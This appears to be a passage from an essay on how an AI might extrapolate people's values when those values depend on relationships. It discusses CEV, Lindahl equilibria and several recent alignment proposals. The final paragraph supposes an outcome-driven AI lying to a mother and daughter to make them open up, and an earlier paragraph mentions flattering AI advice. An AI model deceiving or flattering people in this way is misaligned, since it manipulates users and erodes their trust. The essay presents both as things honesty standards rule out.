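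Bergstrom proved that, even when many people's affections overlap in this way, what he calls a "distributional Lindahl equilibrium" exists and leads to an efficient redistribution of income. In a Lindahl equilibrium, people pay different shares of the cost of a public good, set so that everyone wants the same amount of it. The proof is encouraging because it shows that problems involving overlapping relationships can have a solution. But it concerns how people who already care about each other should share money. An extrapolator would also have to work out how caring for Hugh might change what Moira and Jean want to be like.

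The AI could let Moira decide where to stop adding people. CEV gives weight to people's wishes about how they are extrapolated, and she might accept influence from Jean but not from Jean's husband, who bullied her over the sale of the house. But Jean may not want to become a better sister without him. If so, Moira's limit would determine which Jean the AI modelled, much as the choice of who belongs to a community determined the result of the school vote. CEV avoids the choice by including everyone, but this is possible partly because it may need only a rough picture of each person.

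As a practical compromise, the AI could extrapolate the people Moira is close to in detail and model those further away roughly. It could then extrapolate more of the distant people in detail to see whether her answer changes. If it hardly changes, the AI has probably included enough people. If including Jean's husband changes the answer from 4 days to 1, he matters to it, and the AI should tell Moira so before acting on either number.

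### Roles in recent alignment proposals

Some recent work on AI alignment pays more attention to relationships than the 2004 paper did. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue that aligning an AI with its user or operator isn't enough, because companies, markets and governments may have aims that conflict with what people value. They want to align AI systems and institutions at the same time. They think this requires "thick models of value", which represent how people's values fit together and what justifies them, as well as what people prefer.

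They would probably object to the equation for Moira because it gives the number of days she would want but leaves out why she would give more when Jean does. She might enjoy Jean's company, or think it fair to do her share, or feel ashamed of doing less than her younger sister. The equation treats these reasons alike, but if Moira thought longer, she might stop feeling ashamed and might come to enjoy Jean's company more. An extrapolator therefore needs to know her reasons to predict how her rule will change.

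Edelman and colleagues also describe ways of deciding that don't start from separate preferences. A person may ask what her social role requires, take up "a perspective larger than their own" as a member of a cooperative group, or ask what would happen if everyone in her position reasoned as she does. They write that when several stable outcomes are possible, people can settle on a fair and mutually beneficial one by talking, or by imagining the bargain they would reach if they talked.

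This could help the mother and daughter. If each asks what she should do given what the other is doing, they may stay guarded forever. But if they ask "What should we do?", they will probably choose to be open, because both would be better off. It would help less with Tomek and Lena, who want incompatible things, or with Ruth, who has no partner yet to reason with. A role such as "mother" or "daughter" can also give two people a shared standard, as it did for the Confucians, though the two may disagree about what the role requires.

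The most concrete method that Edelman and colleagues describe is Moral Graph Elicitation, which Klingefjord and colleagues developed. A chatbot interviews people about difficult choices, such as how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. It asks what they would pay attention to when choosing, which helps separate their values from political slogans. Participants then judge whether someone who moves from one value to another becomes wiser in that situation, and a computer combines their judgments into a graph of which values people consider wiser. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

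The method could help an extrapolator decide which way Moira's values should develop. But participants judge whether a person would be wiser to hold one value than another, and the sisters' case also depends on what happens when two people's values change together. Moira might be wiser to value candour if Jean valued it too, but not if Jean used every admission against her. Someone could adapt the interviews to ask about pairs of people, but Edelman and colleagues don't propose this or specify any other way to extrapolate people jointly. They do list a related open question about how economic systems could take account of the ways one person's flourishing depends on a community's well-being.

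Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want AI systems to support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They count close relationships as part of flourishing, which they want to be "user-authored", with individuals and communities deciding for themselves what an AI should aim for. A user could authorise the system to help her act on her higher goals, which they contrast with a system that chooses those goals for her. This approach comes closest to letting the people involved decide. It works well for Mary's wish to be more sociable but is harder to apply to a marriage, where the wife might authorise the AI to help the couple talk more while the husband authorises it to protect his quiet evenings.

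Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position*, object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because it still judges what is right by what humanity would want. They would hold every AI to fixed minimum standards of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and let it adapt to different people's values beyond those. They also want to judge an AI's relationship advice by its results, such as whether it repairs the relationship, rather than by whether the user likes it. That would discourage the flattery that made people less willing to apologise. But they say the user's goal should decide which result counts, so someone would still have to choose when two users wanted different things.

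Kazeev and Phan's insistence on honesty matters when there are two steady states. Suppose the mother and daughter are both guarded. The AI could falsely tell each of them that the other was longing to talk about her troubles. Both would open up, the relationship would improve, and each woman would soon be as open as the AI had claimed. An AI that cared only about the result might well do this. Kazeev and Phan rule it out because they don't allow an AI to weigh a lie against the good it would do. The AI could instead ask the daughter's permission to tell her mother, truthfully, that the daughter would talk about her own troubles if her mother did.
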